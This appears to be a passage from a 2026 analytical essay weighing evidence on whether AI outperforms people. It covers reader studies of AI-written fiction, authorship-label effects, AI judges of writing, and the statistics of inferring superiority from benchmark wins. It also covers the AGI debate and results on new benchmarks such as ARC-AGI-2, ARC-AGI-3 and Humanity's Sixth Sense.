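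### Stories, a quiz and translations in 2026

*Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026), a Villanova University study, used six short stories, three by human authors and three that ChatGPT wrote around similar themes. Each of 1,682 adults read one story after being told, truthfully or not, that a person or an AI had written it, then rated its quality and how absorbing it was (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), the AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and ratings rose by a further 3% when readers believed that a person was the author. About 900 other readers tried to guess whether a person or an AI had written the stories and did no better than chance.

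This is weaker evidence than the number of readers suggests, because the test compared only three AI stories with three human ones. Measuring three Danes and three Swedes hundreds of times each would give very accurate heights for six people, but it wouldn't show which country's people are taller. The 1,682 readers can establish that people liked these three AI stories more than these three human ones, but a different set of stories could easily reverse a lead of 6%. An earlier test by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence used stronger human writers, who had won awards, and PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers still preferred the AI stories. But Lawrence used only eight stories, each about 350 words long.

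In March 2026 the *New York Times* published a quiz that paired five short passages by famous writers with versions by Claude Opus 4.5, which had seen each original and rewritten it in its own voice. More than 86,000 readers took part, and according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, 54% preferred the AI's text. The essay *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* lists the results for each pair:

| Human passage | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
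|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

The human writers tied or won on four of the five passages. On these figures, the AI's overall lead comes entirely from Sagan, the only one of the five who was writing popular science. (The five results average 51% for the AI rather than 54%, probably because the counts come from different days.)

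The quiz may have favoured the AI in some ways and humans in others. In *AI or Humans?*, mleddy (2026) objects that Claude also chose the human passages, not all of which are especially good, but adds that readers of American poetry would probably recognize one at once. FlowingData (2026) notes that such short passages don't need to stay coherent for long, and guesses that longer ones would favour people.

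The essay that lists the results argues for the human passage every time. In Le Guin's passage, lighting a candle casts a shadow, which is true of real candles as well as magic. In Claude's version, a fever that a healer brings down will rise again somewhere else, and the reader has no reason to believe it. A commenter replied with an equally close reading of Claude's answer to Mantel, finding several layers of meaning in its remarks on ambiguous letters. Readers can check both arguments against the passages, whereas the vote shows only that half of the readers didn't prefer Le Guin's.

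Human translators did better in a study of literary translation. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 people to compare published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with versions from an AI system. The participants tended to prefer the human translations, although they correctly identified them only 17 times out of 30. The sample is small, but the participants were avid readers, and the human translations had been made for publication rather than for an experiment.

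### When readers know who wrote it

Readers in Ferstler and colleagues' study also tended to prefer whichever version they believed was human. Researchers can measure the effect of such beliefs by changing only the label on a work. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial episode on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. 556 people chose which version better matched the intended style, such as Cockney or a sonnet. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones and others saw them swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

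| Judges | Chose the AI text, no labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

For people, the two labelled results average 54.7%, almost the same as the result without labels. The labels therefore moved the vote by about 7 points in either direction. This is slightly more than the AI text's 5-point lead over an even split without labels, so the lead disappeared when the labels were correct.

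The effect extends beyond prose. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-made, and Haverals and Martin cite a similar result for music. In *Know Your Author* (2026), however, about 250 readers rated short fiction, and their average ratings of 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label did not differ significantly. With so few readers, the gap between the human and AI labels could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, so the study doesn't rule out a modest label effect.

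Il Foglio concludes that our preference for human authors is an "aesthetic prejudice". Calling it a bias is most justified when a text's origin is irrelevant to the question. Who wrote a passage doesn't affect how Cockney it is, so readers who changed their answer because of the label were probably making a mistake. But the human label named Queneau, so some readers may have deferred to a famous author rather than to a human one. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plain labels such as "Human-authored", but only on the AI models.

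For other questions, it is reasonable to consider where a work came from. Someone moved by a memoir of a shipwreck has good reason to reconsider after learning that nobody experienced it. Likewise, viewers who found less meaning in a painting because they thought a machine had made it may have been answering the question correctly. It is less clear whether that belief should have affected their judgments of beauty, since the two paintings looked exactly alike.

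Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking readers how well made a work is and how much it matters to them. If the label changed only the second answer, the effect would be hard to call a bias. Under either explanation, the label effect isn't evidence that people write better than AI, because a false human label also raises readers' ratings of AI texts.

Read suspects that even in unlabelled tests, people guess from style which text is human and then prefer that one. Readers who choose AI prose may therefore do so because they mistake it for human prose. The translation study fits this explanation, but Haverals and Martin's unlabelled group chose the AI text 55.3% of the time even though nothing in its instructions mentioned AI. Mistaken guesses probably explain some of the preference for AI writing, but not all of it.

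Outside the laboratory, authors have lost publishing deals after being accused of using AI, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, mentions a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI use sold less. Buyers may have avoided these books because they suspected AI, the books may have been worse at full length, or people who generate novels quickly may put less effort into selling them. The sales figures alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

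### AI models as judges of writing

Panels of readers are slow and expensive, so many developers have AI models grade creative writing instead. Haverals and Martin's results are a reason to be cautious about this. Swapping the authorship labels changed the AI judges' choices by 34.3 percentage points, two and a half times as much as it changed people's. Removing the labels would avoid this problem, and without them the models chose almost evenly between GPT-4 and Queneau.

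However, AI judges can disagree with readers even when the labels are removed. In the translation study, readers favoured the human translations, but AI judges and other automatic measures favoured the machine ones, so a company relying on the automatic scores would have reported that AI did better.

Small changes in the question's wording can matter too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measured the taste of small language models by showing them two stories and checking whether "A" or "B" was the more probable next word. In a pilot, asking which story was "better" worked but asking which was "more creative" failed, which is a problem for studies that want to measure creativity in particular.

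*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests how well AI models judge long texts. It includes 263 pairs of creative texts, which 11 professional evaluators scored for creativity, style and emotional resonance after eight hours of training. But AI models wrote both texts in every pair. An AI judge that agreed perfectly with the professionals would therefore have shown that it can rank AI writers against each other, but it might still misjudge a human writer.

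### What one comparison can't detect

A reader who compares two stories can't tell whether the AI writes similar stories for everyone else. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some of 293 writers story ideas from GPT-4. Their 600 evaluators thought the stories with AI ideas were more creative and better written, especially those by the less creative writers, but these stories were also more similar to each other than the ones people wrote unaided.

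People did the writing in that experiment, but later work looks at stories that models write on their own. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites studies of these stories' repetitive plots and tendency toward stability rather than change. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* traces some of the sameness to post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Across 1,389 very short stories by small models, post-training made the writing more predictable. It barely changed how the models judged stories, so a model can write predictable stories without judging them to be better.

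Suppose that readers give an AI story 7 out of 10 and a human story 6, but take off half a point for each similar AI story they have already read. The AI story would score higher in every test with readers new to such stories. For someone who keeps reading them, the average AI score would fall to 6 after five stories, the same as the human score, and to 4.75 after ten. Nobody has measured the penalty for repetition in this way, and it may be small for people who like similar stories, such as some readers of detective novels.

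Blind votes on random pairs are also weak evidence about the best work. Suppose that human stories average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, AI stories average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and both follow bell curves. The AI story wins 69% of random pairs, yet about one human story in 15 scores above 8, compared with roughly one AI story in 30,000. Those few high-scoring stories matter a lot in literature, because readers mostly choose books that somebody has already picked out. It is unknown whether the quality of AI stories varies this little, and the similarity of their plots doesn't prove that it does.

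Most of the texts in these experiments also take only a few minutes to read. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) scored book-length fiction with fixed rules, on the grounds that AI judges can't reliably tell good writing from bad. On one criterion, leaving a mystery unresolved, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored below 8%, while a model trained for fiction reached 32.2%. The suggested explanation is that companies train assistants to answer questions and clear up uncertainty, which works against a novel. An assistant's clarity may therefore help it in comparisons of short texts but hurt it in book-length fiction.

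Opinions of a work can also change over time. In the 1930s, experts accepted Han van Meegeren's forgeries as paintings by Vermeer. Sumner, in *School of Rembrandt, fake Vermeers, and AI art*, remarks that even a mediocre critic can now spot the difference, and that the fakes look worse than Vermeer's weakest work. The experts may have admired the forgeries partly because they believed Vermeer had painted them. Readers could similarly come to think less of AI prose as they learn to recognize its patterns, unless the next models lack those patterns, as the fine-tuned models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment already did.

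Evidence as of late 2026 suggests that many general readers like a short passage by an AI at least as much as one by a competent human writer when they aren't told which is which. The experiments do show that AI can write a page people enjoy. To show that an AI system is better at literature, researchers would have to compare several whole books by each author, let readers stop whenever they wanted, and ask them a year later which books they remembered or wanted to reread. They would also have to wait to see which books other writers learned from. None of these experiments did that, so they don't show whether AI or people are better at literature.

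## Whether untested domains count against general superiority

Many domains are untested, meaning that nobody has adequately compared AI and people in them. Book-length fiction is one, and settling a quarrel between neighbours and running a restaurant for a year are probably others. A claim that AI is superior in general covers these domains too, so anyone who argues about it needs a view on whether the lack of a test counts against the claim.

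### Three views of the burden of proof

Anyone who claims that AI is superior to humans in every domain has to show it, so some sceptics count every untested domain against the claim. Their demand is even more reasonable when the people making the claim chose the tests, as AI companies often do with benchmarks. But untested domains only leave the claim unproven, and critics sometimes treat them as if they showed that people are ahead somewhere.

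A more cautious view is that untested domains are neutral. If nobody has compared AI with people at settling quarrels, both sides should suspend judgment. This holds everyone to the same standard, since the claim that people are better at settling quarrels needs evidence too. But it ignores what results in tested domains may suggest about untested ones. Someone who has heard a pianist play fifty pieces well can reasonably expect the fifty-first to go well.

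Enthusiasts think AI will probably outperform people in untested domains because it has already overtaken them in one domain after another. Everyone reasons from past cases to new ones, and it would be odd to object only when the subject is AI. But success in some domains is poor evidence about very different ones, just as playing fifty piano pieces well is poor evidence that the pianist can cook.

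The first and third views are compatible, because AI's lead in every domain may be unproven even if AI would probably win the next test. The neutral view conflicts with the enthusiasts' view, and the choice between them depends on how well results in tested domains predict results in untested ones.

How much proof to ask for also depends on who would suffer from a mistake. A hospital that wants to replace its grief counsellors with an AI system should first see the system tested on grief counselling. A government worried that an AI system could help build weapons may sensibly assume that it can until tests suggest otherwise.

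Some sceptics make claims that need their own support. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because building it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. This claim covers every machine anyone could ever build, so the weaknesses of today's benchmarks can't establish it.

### What fifty wins would show

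Suppose that somebody had a long and complete list of domains, drew 50 at random, and found that an AI system led in all of them. If the system actually trails in a share q of the domains on the list, the chance of seeing no losses in n draws is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share of losses that the result leaves plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no losses in 50 domains, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that the system trails humans in no more than about 6% of all domains. To lower that figure to 1%, they would need about 300 domains without a loss.

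Fifty wins are much weaker evidence for dominance, which requires a lead in every domain. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the chance of further successes after an unbroken run, assuming every success rate was equally likely at the start. After 50 wins, the chance of winning in the next domain is 51/52, or 98%. But if the list has 200 domains, the chance of winning in all 150 that remain is 51/201, or about 25%. On this assumption, the system very likely leads in nearly every domain but probably not in all of them.

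The 3/n rule comes from medicine, where researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of some side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before relying on a zero, because a trial that never checks patients' hearing won't find hearing loss. *Missing data as data* similarly says that no reports of burglary from 99% of a city's residents would be much better evidence than no reports from 10%.

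The rule also assumes independent draws, but 50 benchmarks rarely cover 50 separate domains. If they overlapped enough to amount to only ten independent draws, the system could plausibly trail humans in as many as 26% of domains.

### Why the tested domains are not a random draw

Researchers write tests for domains where they can state the task clearly and check the answer with little effort, which is much easier for programming than for settling quarrels. The tested domains are therefore not a random sample.

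In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured how evenly 43 AI agent benchmarks cover human occupations. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, and the researchers used an AI model to match a sample of them to a US government database of 1,016 occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time. Most of the testing was in computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of American jobs.

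Benchmarks also rarely test some kinds of digital work. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital, yet management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and law 0.3%. They conclude that convenience explains the choice of tests better than employment or economic value does.

Public benchmarks also leave gaps when coverage is measured by type of activity instead of occupation. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) found benchmarks for only 24 of 41 broad work activities, and the missing 17 were physical and managerial. Wang and colleagues' benchmarks covered 85% of activities on a similar list of 41, but a single task was enough for an activity to count as covered.

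Developers can train AI systems on any task that is easy to grade. A computer can check a million attempts at a programming problem and reward the ones that work, but nobody can check a million attempts at running a restaurant. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts a 2019 argument by the AI researcher François Chollet that developers can produce skill on a benchmark with enough training data, without producing any general ability to reason. The domains with the most tests are therefore likely to be the ones where AI has improved most.

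A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken the inference from a long record of wins. Suppose that there are two hypotheses about an AI system, equally likely at the start:

- Broad ability: the system has a 98% chance of leading people in any domain.
- Narrow ability: it has a 98% chance of leading in domains that are easy to score, but only a 50% chance in those that are hard to score.

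| Domains tested | Result | Probability of broad ability |
|---|---|---|
| 25 easy to score, 25 hard | No losses | Over 99.99% |
| 50 easy to score | No losses | 50% |
| 45 easy to score, 5 hard | No losses | 97% |
| 45 easy to score, 5 hard | One loss, in a hard domain | 37% |

Fifty wins in easily scored domains don't change the odds that the system has broad ability, because those wins are equally likely whether or not it does. In a hard domain, the probability of a win is 0.98 if the system has broad ability and 0.5 if it doesn't. Each win there multiplies the odds by 1.96, so five wins raise them from 1 to 1 to about 29 to 1. A loss in one of the five multiplies the odds by 0.04, which more than cancels the other four wins.

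In practice, training on code may improve a model's reasoning in other domains, and some domains are only moderately hard to score. Still, one more programming benchmark would probably provide less evidence about general superiority than a first decent test of management.

### Which claims survive a few losses

A single loss refutes dominance, no matter how small the domain or how narrow the margin. The claim that AI leads in nearly every domain can still be true after some losses, if its supporters said beforehand how many exceptions they would allow. If they allowed 5% of 200 domains, the system could lose in ten. The claim that AI leads in "most" domains, the wording Stan reports from the Sanders and Casar bill, could still be true after 99 losses out of 200.

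Overall superiority depends more on the size of an AI system's losses than on their number. If the system leads by 10 points in 95 equally weighted domains and trails in five, no deficits on a 100-point scale could put people ahead overall. But a few large deficits could outweigh narrower leads.

If the claim is only that AI can learn to surpass people, a loss in some domain today doesn't count against it. The relevant evidence is how well a system performs after engineers have seriously tried to train it in that domain. This makes the claim harder to refute, so its supporters should say how much training they mean.

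### The argument that general intelligence has arrived

If AI's wins have a general cause, that cause is a better reason to expect more wins than the number of wins so far. In a 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that large language models already have general intelligence. They use inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence, as a doctor does when diagnosing measles from a rash and a fever.

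When a stranger converses sensibly and solves problems in several subjects, people credit them with general intelligence without examining their brain. Chen and colleagues want to apply the same standard to AI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying "no single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates". They consider rival explanations, such as the idea that models merely recombine their training text, and complain that proponents narrow these explanations each time a model succeeds at something new.

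Johnson, who described Chen and colleagues' commentary for the University of California, reports that it sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first covers basic literacy and conversation. The second, the expert tier, includes gold-medal olympiad performance and PhD-level problem solving. The third, the superhuman tier, requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two tiers, but they don't claim that AI is superior to people.

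Even if an AI system has human-level general intelligence, that isn't enough to predict that it would outperform humans in untested domains. A generally intelligent person could learn to run a restaurant, but most beginners would do it worse than people who already run one. General intelligence is a reason to expect the system to be competent in these domains, but we would need further evidence to show that it would be better than humans.

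Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Nature* and then published a longer version. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that benchmarks isolate narrow skills and that similar answers can come from very different processes. It cites a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway. A benchmark that scored only the ratings would not have measured this difference.

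Another part of their reply is already out of date. They played down AI's solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, saying that these mostly recombined known techniques. By September 2026, the 25 Fields medalists who criticized AI companies had accepted that AI could solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. Chen and colleagues complain about this kind of retreat, although the point about news sources doesn't depend on the Erdős argument.

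In *AI and the human mind* (*Nature*, 2026), Vannacci objects to treating people and language models as equally mysterious. Engineers built the models to predict text, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism explains their behaviour without invoking intelligence. On this view, establishing general intelligence would take behaviour that the mechanism couldn't fully explain.

That standard looks impossible to meet. If neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by the firing of neurons, people would be no less intelligent. Knowing how engineers trained a model also leaves a lot unexplained, including which problems it will solve. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the commentary, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

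The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better objection in the comments at Daily Nous, which is that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including whether the answers came from a person or a machine. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store is fruit, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin also imagines a look-up table so large that it contains a good reply to everything anyone could type, and says that nobody would call it intelligent.

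If the replies in Maudlin's table were better than people's, the table would still be superior to people at every task it covered. The objection is therefore stronger against a claim about intelligence than against a claim about results. But it matters for untested domains, because good replies from a table give no reason to expect good performance on tasks it doesn't cover.

Others doubt that intelligence is a single thing that a model either has or lacks. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so that the answer to the title question is yes in one sense and no in another. If so, success at some of these abilities is weaker evidence of the others than Chen and colleagues suppose.

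### Moving the goalposts

Chen and colleagues' complaint about retreating hypotheses is a version of an older one. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people change what counts as real intelligence whenever a machine achieves it. The article also quotes a friend of its author, who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

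Chess is the usual example. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) doubts that anyone in 1974 would have said a machine could play chess without being intelligent. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, people said that chess was only a game with well-defined rules. Some of them may have been making excuses. But Deep Blue couldn't do anything except play chess, so its victory also showed that chess is a poor test of general ability in machines. Anyone who learned this from the match had a good reason to ask for a different test.

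The same blog post goes through four failings of AI that the writer Rob Toews listed in 2021: common sense, continuous learning, cause and effect, and ethical reasoning. In one example, a man goes to a restaurant, orders a steak and leaves a big tip, and Toews said the best AI of the time struggled to say what the man had eaten. By 2024, GPT-4 could answer most questions like this. But it still couldn't retain anything long term without further training, and GPT-5 later scored zero for storing long-term memories on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests.

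A critic who brings up continuous learning in 2026 is therefore repeating an objection that is at least five years old. If a critic instead dropped common sense from the list as soon as models acquired it, and replaced it with something nobody had mentioned before, they would need to justify the change. Dated lists like Toews's are useful because they let other people check whether an objection is new.

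An objection can be sound even if nobody thought of it earlier. People often notice that a skill is important only after they see it missing, as lawyers did when AI systems began to invent precedents. One way to test such an objection is to ask whether the critic would hold the same failing against a person. People have false memories and can be very sure of them, for example, which weakens the claim that a model can't be intelligent because it sometimes makes things up.

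Even fair critics produce a biased sample if they go looking for failures. Suppose that 10,000 people try to trip up an AI system and publish the twenty questions that worked best. Those questions could refute a claim of dominance, but they would be almost useless for estimating how often the system loses, because the critics picked them for making it lose. Companies may similarly pick benchmarks on which their systems do well.

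Enthusiasts can also change the criteria for general intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that the term "artificial general intelligence" originally required flexible competence in new situations, and that some people have weakened it to mean broad success on benchmarks. Daniel Story, another philosopher who commented at Daily Nous, found an example in the *Nature* commentary. Chen and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but they answer critics who mention bodily skills by saying that requiring these shows a bias towards humans. Story points out that their own definition was already based on what humans can do.

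They treat independent action similarly, comparing language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Answering when asked may be enough for intelligence. But deciding what to work on is a useful ability that people have, so a claim of superiority that leaves it out would need a separate justification.

### Domains where people are weak

Untested domains might favor machines as well as people. Yann LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is itself specialized. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his example: "Chess. We suck." People lack the memory to search through the possible moves as a computer does.

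Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but he says a brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also finds people's invention of chess more remarkable than their imperfect play, since their brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

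LeCun and three co-authors developed the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because programs far stronger than him aren't especially hard to write. Goldfeder and colleagues think evolution prepared people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people's intelligence feels general to them because they "can't perceive" their blind spots. Even if a brain could in theory learn anything computable, limited time and memory would restrict it to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

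They have the stronger argument about actual performance. With unlimited time and memory, an ordinary laptop can also compute anything computable once somebody has written the program, so that kind of generality is little help in predicting who would do better on a given test. But Hassabis is right that inventing chess counts for something. No chess program has had to invent a game worth playing for centuries, and a list of domains that includes chess but omits inventing games would leave out the more impressive achievement.

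Benchmarks are also biased toward tasks that people can at least attempt, because a comparison with people needs a human baseline. Test makers have little reason to ask people to hold a million numbers in their heads or find patterns among a thousand variables at a glance. Goldfeder and colleagues name high-dimensional statistics as an area where human intuition is weak and correct answers now matter.

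Suppose a list contains 100 tasks that people do, and an AI system leads in 70 of them. Adding 50 useful tasks that people can hardly do would raise its share to 80% if it led in all 50. Someone could object that people don't care about the added tasks, much as Bostrom's definition counts only domains "of interest". That objection works for reciting a million numbers but not for designing medicines, which people care about a great deal even though they find it hard.

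Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of general intelligence by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. For a claim about superiority to humans, "anything important" seems the fairest choice because it includes tasks people would like to do better and important work that is hard to score. People would still disagree about which tasks are important, but they could give reasons for their views.

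Four researchers propose abandoning checklists of skills because the list of possible skills is endless. They would instead assess "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. This is a good way to test the claim that AI can learn to surpass people, but it still has the sampling problem, because "any task" is as wide a claim as "every domain" and researchers would have to choose which new skills to time.

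### Friends, judges and witnesses

Some of the untested domains that critics list may not be domains of ability. An ability is something that one person can do better than another. Being a child's mother, for example, doesn't depend on being more skilled than other parents, so a neighbour who tells better bedtime stories doesn't become the mother.

Researchers could compare AI systems with people at some of the skills of friendship, such as listening, remembering what someone said last month and knowing when to keep quiet. But friendship also takes a shared history and a concern that goes both ways. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, says that a machine can give a lonely person language but not presence, and that the person may feel consoled while becoming more isolated. Researchers could test the prediction about isolation by following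 lonely people for a year. If presence simply means that another person is there, a machine lacks it by definition, and this doesn't show that AI performs worse than humans.

Judges need both an ability and a role. Brian Leiter, a philosopher of law, argues in the comments on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Models train on written decisions, and judges often have reasons they don't write down. This claim is about ability, so if it is right, a benchmark that compared a model's rulings with those of experienced judges should show the difference.

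Being responsible for the ruling is different from being able to make it. Readers of *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* argued about whether anyone could hold a machine responsible. One suggested that a company made up of a few owners and a chatbot could pay compensation and lose its reputation when the chatbot made a mistake. Another answered that people can switch a machine off, but it doesn't suffer. Whichever is right, responsibility depends on laws and on who can be made to answer for a decision, so a careless judge is responsible for a bad ruling, not the brilliant clerk who would have ruled correctly.

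Experience is harder to classify. Salvaggio contrasts writing code with a study of police brutality, and asks how a language model could behave as if it had felt a baton in its back. Even if a model described the blow more vividly than the person who was hit, it couldn't be a witness, because a witness has to have been there. But experience often produces knowledge, such as how a frightened crowd moves, and researchers can test people and AI systems on it.

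Treating these domains as roles could itself become an excuse if AI enthusiasts removed a domain from the list whenever AI did badly in it. They should remove only the part that nobody can do better or worse. For a grief counsellor, that part is being a fellow human who will also die. The list should still include whether clients sleep better after six months and whether the counsellor notices when one of them needs a doctor.

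## What happened when new abilities were tested

Since May 2025, researchers have published several tests of abilities that earlier benchmarks mostly missed, and AI systems that did well on the older tests did badly on the new ones. On some of the new tests, systems caught up within months. Both the failures and the later improvements are evidence about how AI systems would perform in domains that nobody has tested yet.

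### Four new benchmarks

ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025, a year before the games of ARC-AGI-3. Each of its puzzles shows a few coloured grids turning into other grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests what people can infer from a picture or video beyond what it shows. Questions include whether a car would fit between two parked ones and why someone has stopped running after a bus.

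Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, ask 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them, and check whether a model gets them right every time. (The lead author is Oran Kelly of Google DeepMind, not Kevin Kelly, the writer who called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept.)

| Benchmark | People | Best AI at launch | Latest AI result |
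|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | At least two people solved each task | 3.0% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People could solve every game | Under 1% (March 2026) | Standard setup: 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) and 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra). Adapted setup: 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra). All November 2026 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 93.1% (20 people) | 53.6% (GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) | 59.3% (the same model with tools, on 388 of the 522 tasks) |
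| Humanity's First Exam | Most people can do the tasks | 96% to 98% on one try, 85.8% on average for consistency (five best models, November 2026) | The same |

The November ARC scores appear in two newsletter posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

### How AI caught up on the ARC tests

OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, although *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that it had scored 53% on the first version of the test. The paper treats any score below 5% on the new version as noise. High scores on knowledge tests did not predict high scores on ARC-AGI-2 either. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), language models scored above 90% on many categories of MMLU while they were still below 20% on ARC-AGI-2.

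Part of the gap was deliberate. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The makers also removed evaluation tasks that fewer than two people had solved. This guarantees that people as a group score 100%, although one person could score much lower.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* argued that a model that fails at tasks people find easy must be relying on surface features instead of abstract reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 95.8% on the puzzles makes that harder to believe of newer models. Either they reason more abstractly, or surface features were enough to solve nearly all of the puzzles.

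The same survey cites a study in which 316 people attempted puzzles from the first version. A puzzle's difficulty for people did not correlate with its difficulty for AI systems. If that holds more widely, people can't use their own sense of difficulty to guess which untested domains will be hard for AI.

*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that people scored 100% and leading AI models scored 0% in an early preview of ARC-AGI-3. The paper also describes a program that kept a map of the game states it had reached and searched them systematically. This program easily beat the language models without being generally intelligent, so a good score on these games doesn't require a broad ability to learn.

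Language models soon improved. By September 2026, OpenAI described ARC-AGI-3 as saturated because GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with an adapted setup. The software company MindStudio suggests that the setup helped by preserving the model's reasoning between steps. That seems fair when comparing the model with people, who also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, but unfair when comparing it with older models that ran without the setup. MindStudio adds that the ARC Prize team called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

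In November, which AI system was ahead depended on the setup. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by almost 9 points on the standard setup, but Astra got a perfect score on the adapted one. Eight months after launch, the human lead had disappeared on the adapted setup and become much smaller on the standard one.

### What a picture implies

The gap of nearly 40 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense deserves more weight than the early ARC gaps, because Guo and colleagues don't say they dropped questions that a model answered correctly. They started with 3,466 questions and kept the 522 that passed three rounds of review. Most of the rejected questions needed only sharp eyesight or had answers that were matters of opinion. But requiring reviewers to agree raises the human score, since it removes questions people disagree on.

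Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers from the models by cause. They attributed 53% to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it faced, 41% to missing something implied, and only 5% to faulty reasoning.

Tools for re-examining the image improved scores. Claude Fable 5.1's score on the 388 questions rose from 41.2% to 57.7% when it ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for AI agents. But across the setups with tools, errors about depth hardly fell, because zooming in on a flat picture doesn't add information about depth.

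Models did worst on questions about people, averaging 24.4%, while the human participants got 89.1% of these questions right. In the other three domains, the models averaged 34.1%. Guo and colleagues warn that the "right" answers to the questions about people are the annotators' shared judgments of a stranger's feelings or intentions, so a model that disagreed could sometimes be correct.

Newer models did much better than older ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0% and GPT-6 Astra 53.6%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%. Training on the test can't explain the improvement, because paid annotators wrote new questions for it, and Guo and colleagues published them in October, after all four models existed. Companies may still have trained the models on similar questions. The 25 models tested don't include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap between models and humans may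 already be smaller.

### Easy questions, every time

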